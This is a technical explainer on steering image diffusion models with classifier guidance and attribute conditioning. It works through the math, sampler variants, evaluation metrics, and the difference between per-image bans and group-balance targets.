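# Steering diffusion models with classifier guidance and attribute conditioning, and the limits for ethical constraints

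## Diffusion sampling, attributes and the two kinds of ethical requirement

A diffusion model generates data, most often images, by starting from random noise and removing it over many small steps. Because the image forms gradually, someone can intervene at many points. A small adjustment at each step makes the finished image more likely to show a chosen attribute, such as a certain breed of dog, a face with glasses, or a doctor who is a woman. There are two main ways to make this adjustment. Classifier guidance adds the gradient of a separate classifier, a network that estimates which attributes an image has. The other method shifts the diffusion model's own internal activations while it runs.

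Researchers have tried both classifier guidance and attribute conditioning for ethical purposes, chiefly to balance the groups of people that a generator depicts and to keep prohibited content out of its output. A ban applies to each image, whereas balance applies only to a whole collection, and this difference matters for the mathematics.

### Adding noise and removing it

Training a diffusion model begins with spoiling images. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, the paper that first got high-quality images out of the method, took a clean image $x_0$ and added a little Gaussian noise to every pixel 1,000 times over, shrinking the image slightly each time so that the pixel values stayed on the same overall scale. Nobody has to run those steps one by one. Sums of Gaussian noise are again Gaussian, so the image after $t$ steps is

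$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a draw of standard Gaussian noise and $a_t$ is a number that falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$, the noise level, rises. With the schedule that Ho and colleagues chose, $a_t$ ends near 0.00004. The last $x_t$ then contains the original at less than one per cent of its strength and is pure noise for practical purposes. (Papers disagree about the letter. Ho and colleagues write $\bar\alpha_t$ for this quantity, while Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, a textbook, use the same symbol for its square root.)

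The diffusion model is a neural network, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$, that takes a noisy image and its noise level and predicts the noise in it. For each training example, the training program picks a random image, a random $t$ and a random $\epsilon$, mixes them by the formula above, and penalises the squared difference between the predicted noise and the true noise. Many different clean images could have led to the same $x_t$, so the network cannot predict $\epsilon$ exactly. The prediction that minimises the expected squared error is the average of $\epsilon$ over all the possibilities.

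Rearranging the noising formula turns the predicted noise into a prediction of the clean image, the *denoised estimate*:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{a_t}}.$$

The denoised estimate is also an average, which causes trouble at high noise. Suppose an "image" is a single number that is either −1 or 1 with equal chance, and the noisy value is 0.5. At $a_t = 0.9$, a perfect network gives a denoised estimate of 0.9998, so the clean value is almost certainly 1. At $a_t = 0.01$, the estimate is 0.05, a value that no clean image has. For faces, the estimate at high noise is a blur, perhaps with a faint trace of glasses if some of the possible faces wear them. Luan, Ng and Ling (2026), in *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion*, note that the estimate can be unreliable in the early, high-noise part of sampling, which complicates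 any method that needs to give a classifier a clean image partway through.

Guidance also needs the *score*, written $\nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t)$, where $p_t$ is the probability density of noisy images at level $t$. The score is a direction in pixel space: it is the change to $x_t$ that raises its log-density fastest. The trained network already supplies it, up to a scale factor:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t) \approx -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-a_t}}.$$

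So more likely images lie in the direction opposite to the predicted noise. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, derives the exact relation from Tweedie's identity, which relates the score of a noisy variable to the average of the clean values that could have produced it. Classifier guidance adds a second gradient to the score, that of the log-probability of the wanted attribute.

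To generate an image, the sampler draws pure noise and then moves down one noise level at a time. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, wrote the step in a form that covers the two samplers in common use:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{a_{t-1}}\;\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-a_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + \sigma_t z.$$

The first term is the denoised estimate, scaled for the new noise level. The second puts back most of the noise that the network predicted, and the third adds fresh noise $z$ in an amount $\sigma_t$ that the user chooses. A particular positive choice of $\sigma_t$ gives the DDPM sampler of Ho and colleagues, in which the same starting noise can lead to different images. Setting $\sigma_t = 0$ gives DDIM, in which the starting noise completely determines the result. Switching between the two requires no retraining. Song and colleagues found that DDIM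 made high-quality images 10 to 50 times faster than DDPM, because its image quality suffers less when steps are skipped. They also found that DDIM images from the same starting noise kept their broad features when the number of steps changed. This consistency helps in studying steering, because a researcher can hold the starting noise fixed and see what the nudge alone changed.

Lu shows that, with an exact score, the random and deterministic samplers produce the same distribution of images at every noise level, even though their individual paths differ. This equivalence doesn't apply to arguments about single steps or paths. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021), which popularized classifier guidance, therefore had to derive it separately for each sampler.

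A diffusion model samples images from a distribution rather than searching for the best one. In Lu's example of a distribution with two separate peaks of equal weight, an optimiser can correctly return either peak, but a sampler has to visit both equally often. A good sampler therefore also reproduces the imbalances of its training data, and more accurate sampling would not remove them. For example, most faces in FFHQ, a widely used collection of face photographs, appear to be between 20 and 50 years old, and Luan and colleagues found that a diffusion model trained on it had learned the same skew.

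### Attributes

An attribute $y$ is a label that can apply to an image, such as "wears glasses" or "is a corgi", and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the label applies given the image $x$. In practice, a classifier estimates this probability, so the estimate reflects the classifier's categories and mistakes. The face classifier that Luan and colleagues used has two genders, three age bands and four racial groups, one of which merges White, Middle Eastern and Latino Hispanic faces. Steering with it can balance the four groups but can't control the mix within the merged one.

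During sampling the image is still noisy, so the relevant probability is $p(y \mid x_t)$. At high noise, $x_t$ could have come from almost any face, so the probability of glasses is close to the share of training faces with glasses. This probability moves towards 0 or 1 as the noise falls and the face becomes clear.

### Measuring quality and variety

Steering is of little use if the images all show the attribute but are incoherent or look the same. Papers on steering mostly report some of four metrics, each of which depends on a network trained to classify photographs.

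The Inception Score is high when the Inception network confidently assigns each generated image to one class of ImageNet (a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes) and the images together cover all the classes. It does not measure variety within a class, so, as Dhariwal and Nichol point out, a generator that had memorised a small part of the dataset would still score well.

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer et al., 2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with a reference set of real ones. FID fits a Gaussian to the Inception network's internal features for each set and measures the distance between the two Gaussians. That distance is the sum of two terms. The first is the squared distance between the average features of the real and generated images. The second compares the covariances, meaning how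 widely the features vary and which of them vary together, and is zero only when the covariances match. A lower FID is better, but a high one doesn't show whether the images are poor or lack variety, because both raise the score.

Precision and recall measure those two separately. Precision is the share of generated images that look like real ones, and recall is the share of real images that the generator could have produced. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) represents each real image as a point in feature space, surrounded by a sphere that reaches to its third-nearest neighbour. A generated image counts as realistic if it falls inside any of the spheres. Recall is computed the same way with the two sets swapped. Precision alone doesn't detect a lack of variety, since a generator that made the same flawless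 portrait every time would have high precision. Recall doesn't measure how good the typical image is.

FID remains the default metric, so its failures matter most. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared four set-ups of StyleGAN, an older kind of face generator. One set-up in which nearly every image was visibly broken scored about as well on FID as one with good but less varied faces, and the set-up with the best score had obvious distortions. These failures come partly from the features FID uses. A network trained for recognition learns to ignore texture and sharpness, which people notice at once, and real features do not follow the Gaussian distribution that FID assumes, as *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues. FID is particularly weak on faces because its Inception network was trained on ImageNet rather than portraits. *When Are Two Scores Better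 Than One?* (2026) cites evidence that FID underrates diffusion models on FFHQ compared with human judges.

How FID weighs precision against recall also depends on the reference set. According to *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026), it tracks precision more closely on narrow collections such as FFHQ and recall more closely on broad ones such as ImageNet, where FID can get worse while precision improves. This seems to conflict with the StyleGAN results, in which FID favoured recall on FFHQ itself. It is probably safest to assume that FID doesn't show what changed unless precision and recall are reported with it.

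Recall and FID also have limits as measures of group balance. Recall measures whether the generator can produce images in a region of feature space, not how often it does, so a generator that drew one woman for every fifty men could in principle have perfect recall. FID responds to proportions, but it compares them with those of the reference set, so if the reference set is mostly men, an evenly balanced batch may score worse for being balanced. Luan and colleagues dealt with this by resampling the reference images to match each target. In their tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the FID of the same unsteered generator ranged from 15.3 to 17.4 as the target changed.

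### A rule for every image, or a proportion over many

A company might require that no image from an image generator show certain prohibited content, and that half of the pictured doctors be women.

The ban applies to each image separately. Given an agreed definition of X, a person can tell whether an image breaks the rule without looking at the generator's other images.

Now take one picture of a male doctor. In a batch with 49 other men and 50 women, the requirement about doctors holds. In a batch with 99 other men, it fails. The picture is the same in both, so nothing in it could have settled the matter. The requirement is a statement about the distribution that the images come from. Luan and colleagues make the point in terms of optimisation: a goal for a population generally cannot take the form of a reward $r(x)$ for a single sample. Someone might try anyway, and reward each image for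 having $p(\text{woman} \mid x) = 0.5$. The images that win are then the ones the classifier cannot place. The generator would drift towards ambiguous faces, which is not the same as a batch that is half women. ("Generally" is there because of the extremes. A target share of 0% or 100% does turn into a rule for every image, and a ban on X is just a target share of zero.)

Rare errors also matter more for a ban than for a required proportion. If a generator keeps to a ban in 99.9% of cases, a million images contain about a thousand violations, and one may be enough to do the harm. A thousand errors in a million images of doctors would change the share of women by a tenth of a percentage point, too little to notice. But a proportion is harder to check. A generator that draws women half of the time, independently for each image, will produce exactly five women in a batch of ten only about one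 time in four, and about one batch in nine will have eight or more doctors of the same gender. It takes around 1,000 images for the observed share to fall reliably within three percentage points of one half. So whoever sets the requirement has to say whether it applies to each batch or only to the long-run average.

They also have to choose the target proportion, since nothing in the mathematics singles out one half. Luan and colleagues gave their method gender targets of 2:8 and 7:3 as well as an even split.

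### Why people steer at sampling time

Steering a diffusion model at sampling time usually takes less compute than retraining the generator on better data or fine-tuning it. For their ImageNet model at a resolution of 256 × 256 pixels, Dhariwal and Nichol used 916 V100-days (days of work for one Nvidia V100 processor) to train the generator and 46, about a twentieth as much, to train the classifier that steers it. The saving is smaller when steering is compared with fine-tuning, since fine-tuning an existing generator takes far less compute than training one from scratch.

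Flexibility is the better argument for steering. Developers often do not know at training time what users, regulators or their own policy will require, and those requirements may change after release. With steering, they can meet a new target by adding a classifier or changing a setting, without changing the generator's weights. The operator can also turn the steering off to restore the original model.

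Classifier guidance shifts computation to sampling. Each step requires the classifier's gradient as well as the generator's prediction, and the operator must repeat this extra computation for every image.

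## Classifier guidance, step by step

An ordinary sampler follows the score of all noisy images, $\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t)$. To draw only images with an attribute $y$, it must follow the score of noisy images with that attribute, $\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t\mid y)$. One way to get this conditional score is to train a new generator on labelled images. Classifier guidance keeps the old generator and uses a classifier to compute the difference between the two scores.

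### The derivation

Bayes' rule gives the density of noisy images that have the attribute:

$$p_t(x_t\mid y)=\frac{p_t(x_t)\,p_t(y\mid x_t)}{p(y)}.$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The next move is to take the gradient with respect to $x_t$. The denominator $p(y)$ is the overall share of images with the attribute, which is the same whatever $x_t$ is, so its gradient is zero and it drops out:

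$$\underbrace{\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t\mid y)}_{\text{conditional score}}=\underbrace{\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t)}_{\text{from the generator}}+\underbrace{\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(y\mid x_t)}_{\text{from the classifier}}.$$

Backpropagation computes the second gradient, as it does when training a neural network, but here it differentiates with respect to the input image instead of the network's weights.

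The derivation is exact up to this point, but the formula uses the true $p_t(y\mid x_t)$ for *noisy* images, which a trained classifier only estimates. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) defines the resulting guidance error as the squared distance between the true gradient and the classifier's, averaged over noisy images that have the attribute. Training a classifier to keep this error small is a separate problem. The derivation also applies to data other than images, and *Repurposing a Speech Classifier for Guided Diffusion-Based Speech Generation* (2026) goes through the same steps for audio.

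In practice people multiply the classifier's gradient by a guidance scale $s$:

$$\text{guided score}=\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t)+s\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(y\mid x_t).$$

Setting $s=0$ switches guidance off, and $s=1$ gives the conditional score from Bayes' rule. Values above 1 push harder towards the attribute, usually at some cost in variety. (Papers also write the scale as $\gamma$, $\omega$ or $\lambda$.)

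### Where the method came from

The idea dates from the paper that introduced diffusion models, *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015). In it, Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues showed how to multiply the distribution a model had learned by a second function $r(x)$, which could be any bounded positive function. The sampler can do this one step at a time. If $r$ is smooth enough, each step keeps its Gaussian shape and only its mean moves. They used the method to restore noisy images and to fill a 100 × 100 pixel hole in a photograph of bark, without a classifier in either case. For the bark, $r$ required the known pixels to keep their values, which the sampler can impose exactly, without a gradient.

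Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues left the choice of $r$ at each noise level open and used the same function throughout. But if the goal is to sample images with attribute $y$, Bayes' rule gives the right function at level $t$ as $p_t(y\mid x_t)$, which changes with the noise.

*Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), which also had Sohl-Dickstein among its authors, put this function in. The paper treats sampling as the limit of infinitely many tiny steps, described by a stochastic differential equation:

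$$dx=\big\{f(x,t)-g(t)^2\big[\nabla_x\log p_t(x)+\nabla_x\log p_t(y\mid x)\big]\big\}\,dt+g(t)\,d\bar w.$$

Here $f$ describes how the noising process shrinks the image, $g$ sets how much noise it adds, and $d\bar w$ is fresh noise. Time runs backwards during sampling, so the minus sign moves $x$ towards more likely images. (*A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) counts time from noise to data, so it has a plus sign instead.) The 2020 paper tested the equation by training a classifier on noisy versions of CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. The classifier's gradients steered a generator trained without labels to produce images of a chosen class, such as cars or horses. There was no scale factor, which is equivalent to setting $s = 1$.

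Dhariwal and Nichol credited both papers. They applied the method to ImageNet, added the scale $s$ after finding that a scale of 1 was too weak for their unconditional generator, and gave separate algorithms for the random and deterministic samplers.

### The random sampler

At each step, the unguided random sampler draws the next image $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$, which both depend on $x_t$. In the step formula given earlier, $\mu$ is the sum of the first two terms and $\Sigma$ is $\sigma_t^2$ for every pixel. Dhariwal and Nichol's generator also learned the variance, so the variance could differ between pixels. Their first algorithm runs as follows.

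1. Draw $x_T$ from pure Gaussian noise.
2. For each $t$ from $T$ down to 1, run the generator on $x_t$ to get $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.
3. Run the classifier on $x_t$ and backpropagate to get $g=\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t)$.
4. Draw $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu+s\,\Sigma\,g$ and variance $\Sigma$.
5. After the last step, return $x_0$.

Only steps 3 and 4 differ from ordinary sampling. The first line is a slight approximation, since strictly the starting noise should also depend on $y$. This hardly matters because images with and without the attribute are nearly indistinguishable at the highest noise level.

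Why should the mean move by exactly $\Sigma g$? The sampler ought to draw $x_{t-1}$ from the images that are both a plausible next step and likely to have the attribute. Dhariwal and Nichol prove that the correct distribution is a product:

$$p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,y)\;\propto\;p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,p(y\mid x_{t-1}).$$

The proof relies on the noising process being independent of the label $y$. Since $x_t$ is $x_{t-1}$ with more noise, $x_t$ gives no further information about $y$ once $x_{t-1}$ is known.

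The trouble is that nobody can easily sample from this product, because the second factor is a neural network. So Dhariwal and Nichol followed Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues and replaced its logarithm with a straight-line approximation around $\mu$ (a first-order Taylor expansion):

$$\log p(y\mid x_{t-1})\approx \log p(y\mid\mu)+(x_{t-1}-\mu)^{\!\top} g.$$

The logarithm of the Gaussian factor is $-\tfrac12(x_{t-1}-\mu)^{\!\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x_{t-1}-\mu)$ plus a constant. Adding the linear term and completing the square gives

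$$-\tfrac12\,(x_{t-1}-\mu-\Sigma g)^{\!\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x_{t-1}-\mu-\Sigma g)+\text{constant},$$

which is again a Gaussian with variance $\Sigma$, now centred on $\mu+\Sigma g$. Multiplying $g$ by $s$ gives the fourth line of the algorithm. The factor $\Sigma$ means that the classifier moves a pixel further where the generator leaves more room for it to vary.

The straight line is a good approximation only if the classifier's gradient stays roughly constant over the range of images that one step might produce. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this low-curvature assumption, which is that the second derivatives of $\log r$ are much smaller than $\Sigma^{-1}$ everywhere. Using more steps makes the condition easier to meet, because each step has a smaller variance and $\Sigma^{-1}$ is therefore larger. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical introduction, states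 the shift as a lemma that holds to first order for small steps, so the lemma does not cover a sampler that takes a few large steps. A classifier whose output changes abruptly between similar images also breaks the assumption, even if its labels are accurate.

The derivation evaluates the gradient at $\mu$, the expected next image, but the printed algorithm evaluates it at the current image $x_t$. The two points are close together when the steps are small. Using $x_t$ has the minor advantage that the classifier can run without waiting for the generator's output.

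### The deterministic sampler

The same argument fails for DDIM. When $\sigma_t=0$, the distribution of the next image is concentrated on a single point, and multiplying it by any positive function and rescaling leaves it unchanged. The shift $s\Sigma g$ is likewise zero for every $s$, because $\Sigma=0$. If the first algorithm were applied literally to DDIM, it would run the classifier at every step without affecting the image.

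Dhariwal and Nichol therefore went back to the score. DDIM needs only the predicted noise, and the predicted noise is the score multiplied by $-\sqrt{1-a_t}$. Replacing the score with the guided score changes the predicted noise to

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-s\,\sqrt{1-a_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t).$$

Their second algorithm again starts from pure noise. At each level it computes $\hat\epsilon$ and then takes the usual DDIM step with $\hat\epsilon$ in place of $\epsilon_\theta$. The predicted noise enters that step twice, so guidance changes the denoised estimate as well as the noise that goes back in. (As printed, the line for $\hat\epsilon$ omits $s$, even though the algorithm lists $s$ as an input. This looks like a slip, because the paper reports the scales used with this sampler.)

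For small steps, the classifier moves the image about half as far per step in the deterministic sampler as in the random one. The half comes from the deterministic version of the equation in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, which multiplies the score by $\tfrac12 g(t)^2$ instead of $g(t)^2$. At $s=1$, the two samplers are still equivalent if the networks are exact, because without fresh noise there is less for the score to counteract. At other scales this equivalence isn't guaranteed, and a scale that suits one sampler may not suit the other. For resolutions of 128, 256 and 512 pixels, Dhariwal and Nichol chose scales of 0.5, 1 and 4 with 250 random steps, but 1.25, 2.5 and 9 with 25 DDIM steps. They changed the sampler and the number of steps together, so it isn't clear which change led to the larger scales.

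Those scales also come from generators that took the class label as an input. Such a generator supplies $\nabla\log p_t(x_t\mid y)$, which by Bayes' rule already contains one copy of the classifier's gradient. With exact networks, guiding it at scale $s$ is the same as guiding an unconditional generator at scale $1+s$. Comparing scales across papers therefore requires knowing which kind of generator each paper used.

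### A worked example with two groups

In one dimension the whole calculation fits on a page. Suppose the clean data are single numbers that come from two equally common groups, a left-hand group $N(-2,1)$ and a right-hand group $N(2,1)$. The goal is to draw from the right-hand group. Take a noise level at which the signal factor $\sqrt{a_t}$ is 0.5, so that

$$x_t=0.5\,x_0+\sqrt{0.75}\;\epsilon.$$

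The noise moves the group centres to −1 and 1. Each group keeps a variance of $0.25\times1+0.75=1$. Suppose the sampler has reached $x_t=-0.3$, slightly on the wrong side of 0.

For this mixture, the unconditional score is $-x_t+\tanh(x_t)$, which is $0.3-0.291$, or about 0.009, because the pulls toward the two groups almost cancel. The true probability of the right-hand group is $1/(1+e^{-2x_t})$, or 0.354, and the gradient of its logarithm is $2\times(1-0.354)$, or about 1.291. Adding this gradient to the unconditional score gives 1.3, which exactly matches the conditional score computed directly from the right-hand group, $N(1,1)$, as $1-x_t$.

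| Scale $s$ | Guided score | Shift of the mean, random sampler | Denoised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0 | −0.59 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 0.026 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 3.88 | 0.077 | 5.22 |

The third column assumes a step variance of 0.02, which gives the noise a standard deviation of about 0.14. At $s=1$ the shift is less than a fifth of that, so guidance works by accumulating small shifts over many steps. The low-curvature assumption holds well here because the second derivative of the classifier's log-probability is about −0.9, compared with a magnitude of $1/0.02=50$ for the Gaussian. Allowing for the curvature would reduce the shift by about 2% at $s=1$ and 5% at $s=3$. If the step variance were 0.5, as it might be with only a few very large steps, the straight-line approximation would overestimate the shift by nearly half even at $s=1$.

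At $s=3$ there is a different problem. The guided score is $0.009+3\times1.291$, about 3.88, which is far outside the range of conditional scores at this point. The score is −0.7 for the left-hand group and 1.3 for the right-hand group, and any mixture of the two falls between them. The denoised estimate is 5.22, more than three standard deviations above the centre of the right-hand group, where clean data almost never occur. The sample does not move all the way there in one step, and the classifier's gradient fades as $x_t$ moves right and the probability approaches 1, but this step still moves the sample towards that region.

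Dhariwal and Nichol justified the scale by noting that $s\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x)$ is the gradient of $\log p(y\mid x)^s$. Guidance with $s=3$ would then target the tilted distribution, proportional to $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^3$. The identity is correct at any single noise level. For clean data, however, the tilted distribution is almost the same as the right-hand group, because nearly every clean value clearly belongs to one group, and cubing a probability close to 0 or 1 barely changes it. Adding noise to that tilted distribution and computing its score at $x_t=-0.3$ gives about 1.42, not 3.88.

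The discrepancy arises because 0.354 is an average of $p(y\mid x_0)$ over all the clean values that could have led to $x_t$. Cubing that average gives 0.04, while averaging the cubes gives 0.31. The right score for noisy versions of the tilted data requires the average of the cubes, which the sampler has no access to. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024) raises the same problem for classifier-free guidance, which replaces the classifier's gradient with the difference between a generator's conditional and unconditional predictions. The scaled scores need not belong to any valid noising process, so the usual proofs that diffusion sampling is correct no longer apply.

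### Steering towards several attributes

To ask for a woman with glasses, the obvious approach is to run two classifiers and add both gradients to the score, each with its own scale:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t)+s_1\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(y_1\mid x_t)+s_2\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(y_2\mid x_t).$$

*Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (2022) derived the equivalent sum for classifier-free guidance. With both scales at 1, the sum is the exact conditional score if the attributes are conditionally independent given $x_t$, meaning that $p_t(y_1,y_2\mid x_t)$ equals $p_t(y_1\mid x_t)\,p_t(y_2\mid x_t)$. Under this condition, once the noisy image is known, one label gives no information about the other. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Attribute Generation of Single Cells with CFGen* (2024) states this as a formal condition for its own version of the sum.

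If the two classifiers detect the same attribute under different names, adding their gradients counts the evidence twice. In the worked example, the guided score becomes 2.59 instead of 1.3. An operator who set both scales to 1 would unknowingly be running at $s=2$. Attributes that only partly overlap, such as "elderly" and "grey hair", should produce a milder version of the same error.

*Z-Magic* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2025) stresses that attributes that are independent in the training data can still be dependent given a noisy image. Suppose dark hair and dim lighting occur independently in the training photographs. If a noisy image is dark at the top, either could be the reason, so learning that the room was bright makes dark hair much more likely.

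Noise creates most of this dependence. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) uses blond hair and gender as its example of two attributes to combine. In a clear photograph both are usually visible, so learning one label adds nothing about the other. In a very noisy one neither is visible, and the best guess depends on how often the two occur together. If most blond people in the training data are women, the gradient for "blond" also pulls towards women, and the gradients for "blond" and "man" partly oppose each other. This is the averaging problem again, since an average of products is not generally the product of the averages. *MCMC-Correction of Score-Based Diffusion Models for Model Composition* (2023) makes the same point for products of models in general, where the factorisation strictly holds only at $t=0$, on clean data. *Diffusion Models with Double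 Guidance* (2025) objects to summed attribute scores on the same grounds.

This matters for ethical uses because the combinations people want to steer towards are often the ones that the training data lack.

The direct remedy is a single classifier for the combined label, which estimates $p_t(y_1,y_2\mid x_t)$ without assuming independence. Training it requires images that carry both labels, and the number of combinations grows fast. Combining every gender, age band and racial group in the face classifier that Luan and colleagues used would take 24 classes, some of which would probably have few training examples.

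Deng and colleagues instead use the chain rule of probability, which holds whether or not the attributes are independent:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y_1,y_2\mid x_t)=\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y_1\mid x_t)+\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y_2\mid y_1,x_t).$$

An ordinary classifier doesn't supply the last term. Their method approximates it by taking a provisional step towards the first attribute, computing the second attribute's gradient at the resulting image, and tracing that gradient back to $x_t$. When they generated a face to match a reference identity, a text description and a set of facial landmarks, this gave lower errors on all three than plain addition did, which is decent evidence that the order-aware gradient helps. They also observe that the separate gradients for landmarks and identity are nearly perpendicular, but this is weaker evidence because, as they acknowledge, almost any two random directions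 are nearly perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions. With three or more attributes, the exact chain rule requires increasingly high derivatives, so they use a heuristic that treats the attributes in pairs.

### The cost of each step

An unguided step takes one forward pass through the generator. Classifier guidance adds one forward pass and one backward pass through the classifier, so a 250-step image needs 250 of each. Dhariwal and Nichol's generator for 256 × 256 images had 554 million parameters, and their classifier had 54 million. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to computing time, but with a classifier that much smaller, guidance probably added far less computation per step than a second pass through the generator, which classifier-free guidance normally requires.

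The backward pass stops at $x_t$ without going through the generator. This saves a lot of memory, because backpropagating through a network requires storing its intermediate results. Deng and colleagues' method loses this saving because it traces the second gradient back through the provisional step, which requires differentiating the generator too.

Adding the gradients of separate classifiers requires another forward and backward pass for each additional attribute. A single network with several outputs avoids most of this extra computation because the operator can sum the log-probabilities, weighted by their scales, and backpropagate once.

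## Choosing a classifier whose gradient can steer

Classifier guidance needs the gradient of $\log p_t(y\mid x_t)$, where $x_t$ is a noisy image. Most existing classifiers are built for clean photographs, and their output on noisy images can be worthless. Three common solutions are training a new classifier on noisy images, applying an ordinary classifier to the denoised estimate, and getting the gradient from the generator itself (classifier-free guidance).

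The sampler uses only the gradient of the classifier's log-probability, so a classifier with nearly perfect accuracy is still unsuitable if its gradient is useless for steering.

### A classifier trained on noisy images

The direct solution is to train the classifier on images like those it will receive during sampling. Each training step picks a labelled image and a random noise level, adds noise with the generator's own formula, and gives the classifier the noisy image and the noise level. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. At very high noise, the best prediction is the attribute's overall share in the data, so the gradient is correctly close to zero.

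The main argument for this approach is that the classifier estimates exactly the quantity in the derivation. Its gradient is also cheap to compute.

The drawback is the extra training. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) notes that most pre-trained classifiers are unsuitable for very noisy inputs, and that a classifier has only a finite list of labels. Steering towards an attribute outside that list requires collecting labelled images and training again. A generator with a different noising process also needs a new classifier.

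### An ordinary classifier on the denoised estimate

Ordinary classifiers fail on noisy images surprisingly early. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compares two copies of a small image network, one trained on clean photographs and the other on noisy ones. Both were trained to detect the label "female" in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, at 64 × 64 pixels. The clean-trained copy did no better than guessing before step 100 of the 400 noising steps. With the paper's noise schedule, the image at step 100 still has about 88% of its original strength, and a person could probably still recognise the face.

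The obvious fix is to denoise first. The generator already provides a denoised estimate $\hat{x}_0$ at every step, so the sampler can give that to the classifier in place of $x_t$. The chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the noisy image:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid \hat{x}_0)=J^{\top}\,\nabla_{\hat{x}_0}\log p(y\mid \hat{x}_0),\qquad J=\frac{\partial \hat{x}_0}{\partial x_t}.$$

This is called training-free guidance, since neither network needs new training. An operator can use whatever classifier already exists, including one that somebody else trained and audited. Sampling takes much more memory, however, because multiplying by $J^{\top}$ means backpropagating through the generator as well as the classifier. Many generators also work on a compressed version of the image, so the sampler has to decode the estimate into pixels at every step before the classifier can use it.

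Vaeth and colleagues found that the denoised estimate restored high accuracy and made the gradients much more stable, though still less stable than those of the noise-trained classifier. They measured stability by adding the same noise pattern to one photograph at two neighbouring levels, then dividing the change in the gradient by the change in the image. A high value means that the gradient points in very different directions from one step to the next.

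They got most of the remaining way by averaging the gradients over steps:

$$v_t = \beta\,v_{\text{previous}} + (1-\beta)\,g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the current gradient and $v_t$ is what the sampler uses. With $\beta=0.99$, the average covers roughly the last hundred steps, and the stability matched that of the noise-trained classifier over the less noisy half of the process. A variant modelled on the Adam optimiser, which also rescales the gradients by their recent size, was less stable at high noise.

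With neither the denoised estimate nor averaging, guidance from the ordinary classifier pushed sampling so far off course that it produced no usable images. With both, and a guidance scale of 150, it reached an FID of 13.9 against real photographs labelled female, better than the noise-trained classifier achieved at any scale tested. The experiments also covered SportBalls, a synthetic set of three kinds of ball, and CelebA-HQ, where the method steered an existing face generator at 256 × 256 pixels.

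| Test | Target accuracy | FID against the target class | FID against all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SportBalls, unguided | 29.6% | 155.2 | 54.4 |
| SportBalls, guided towards baseballs | 91.1% | 18.5 | 69.6 |
| CelebA-HQ, guided towards "female" | over 99% | 7.5 lower than unguided | 5.1 higher than unguided |

The values in the last column get worse partly because a batch from one class should differ from the whole dataset. The accuracy column is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same classifier both steered the images and measured their accuracy. On CelebA-HQ, Vaeth and colleagues describe male faces as "slightly altered towards what the classifier believes are female features".

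### Why the early steps are hard

At high noise, the denoised estimate is a blur unlike anything in an ordinary classifier's training data, so using it in place of the noisy image still gives the classifier an unfamiliar input.

The earlier example of an "image" that is either −1 or 1 shows how much this can matter. At $a_t=0.01$ and a noisy value of 0.5, the denoised estimate is 0.05 and the true probability of 1 is 0.525. Suppose two classifiers trained on clean values give the probability of 1 as $1/(1+e^{-20x})$ and $1/(1+e^{-200x})$. Both are practically perfect on −1 and 1, so no test on clean data would separate them, but the guidance depends on their behaviour between −1 and 1, which didn't matter in training. At the estimate of 0.05, the first gives a gradient about 5.6 times too large, and the second gives one about 115 times too small.

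Coarse attributes tend to be settled during these same early steps. In *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026) recorded a generator's internal activations while it made images of ten kinds of object, and trained simple linear classifiers to predict what the finished image would show. The activations were informative even at high noise, but when they added that much noise to real photographs, the activations predicted the label barely better than chance. The results are compatible because a deterministic sampler's current image determines the finished image, whereas a heavily noised photograph has lost most traces of its label.

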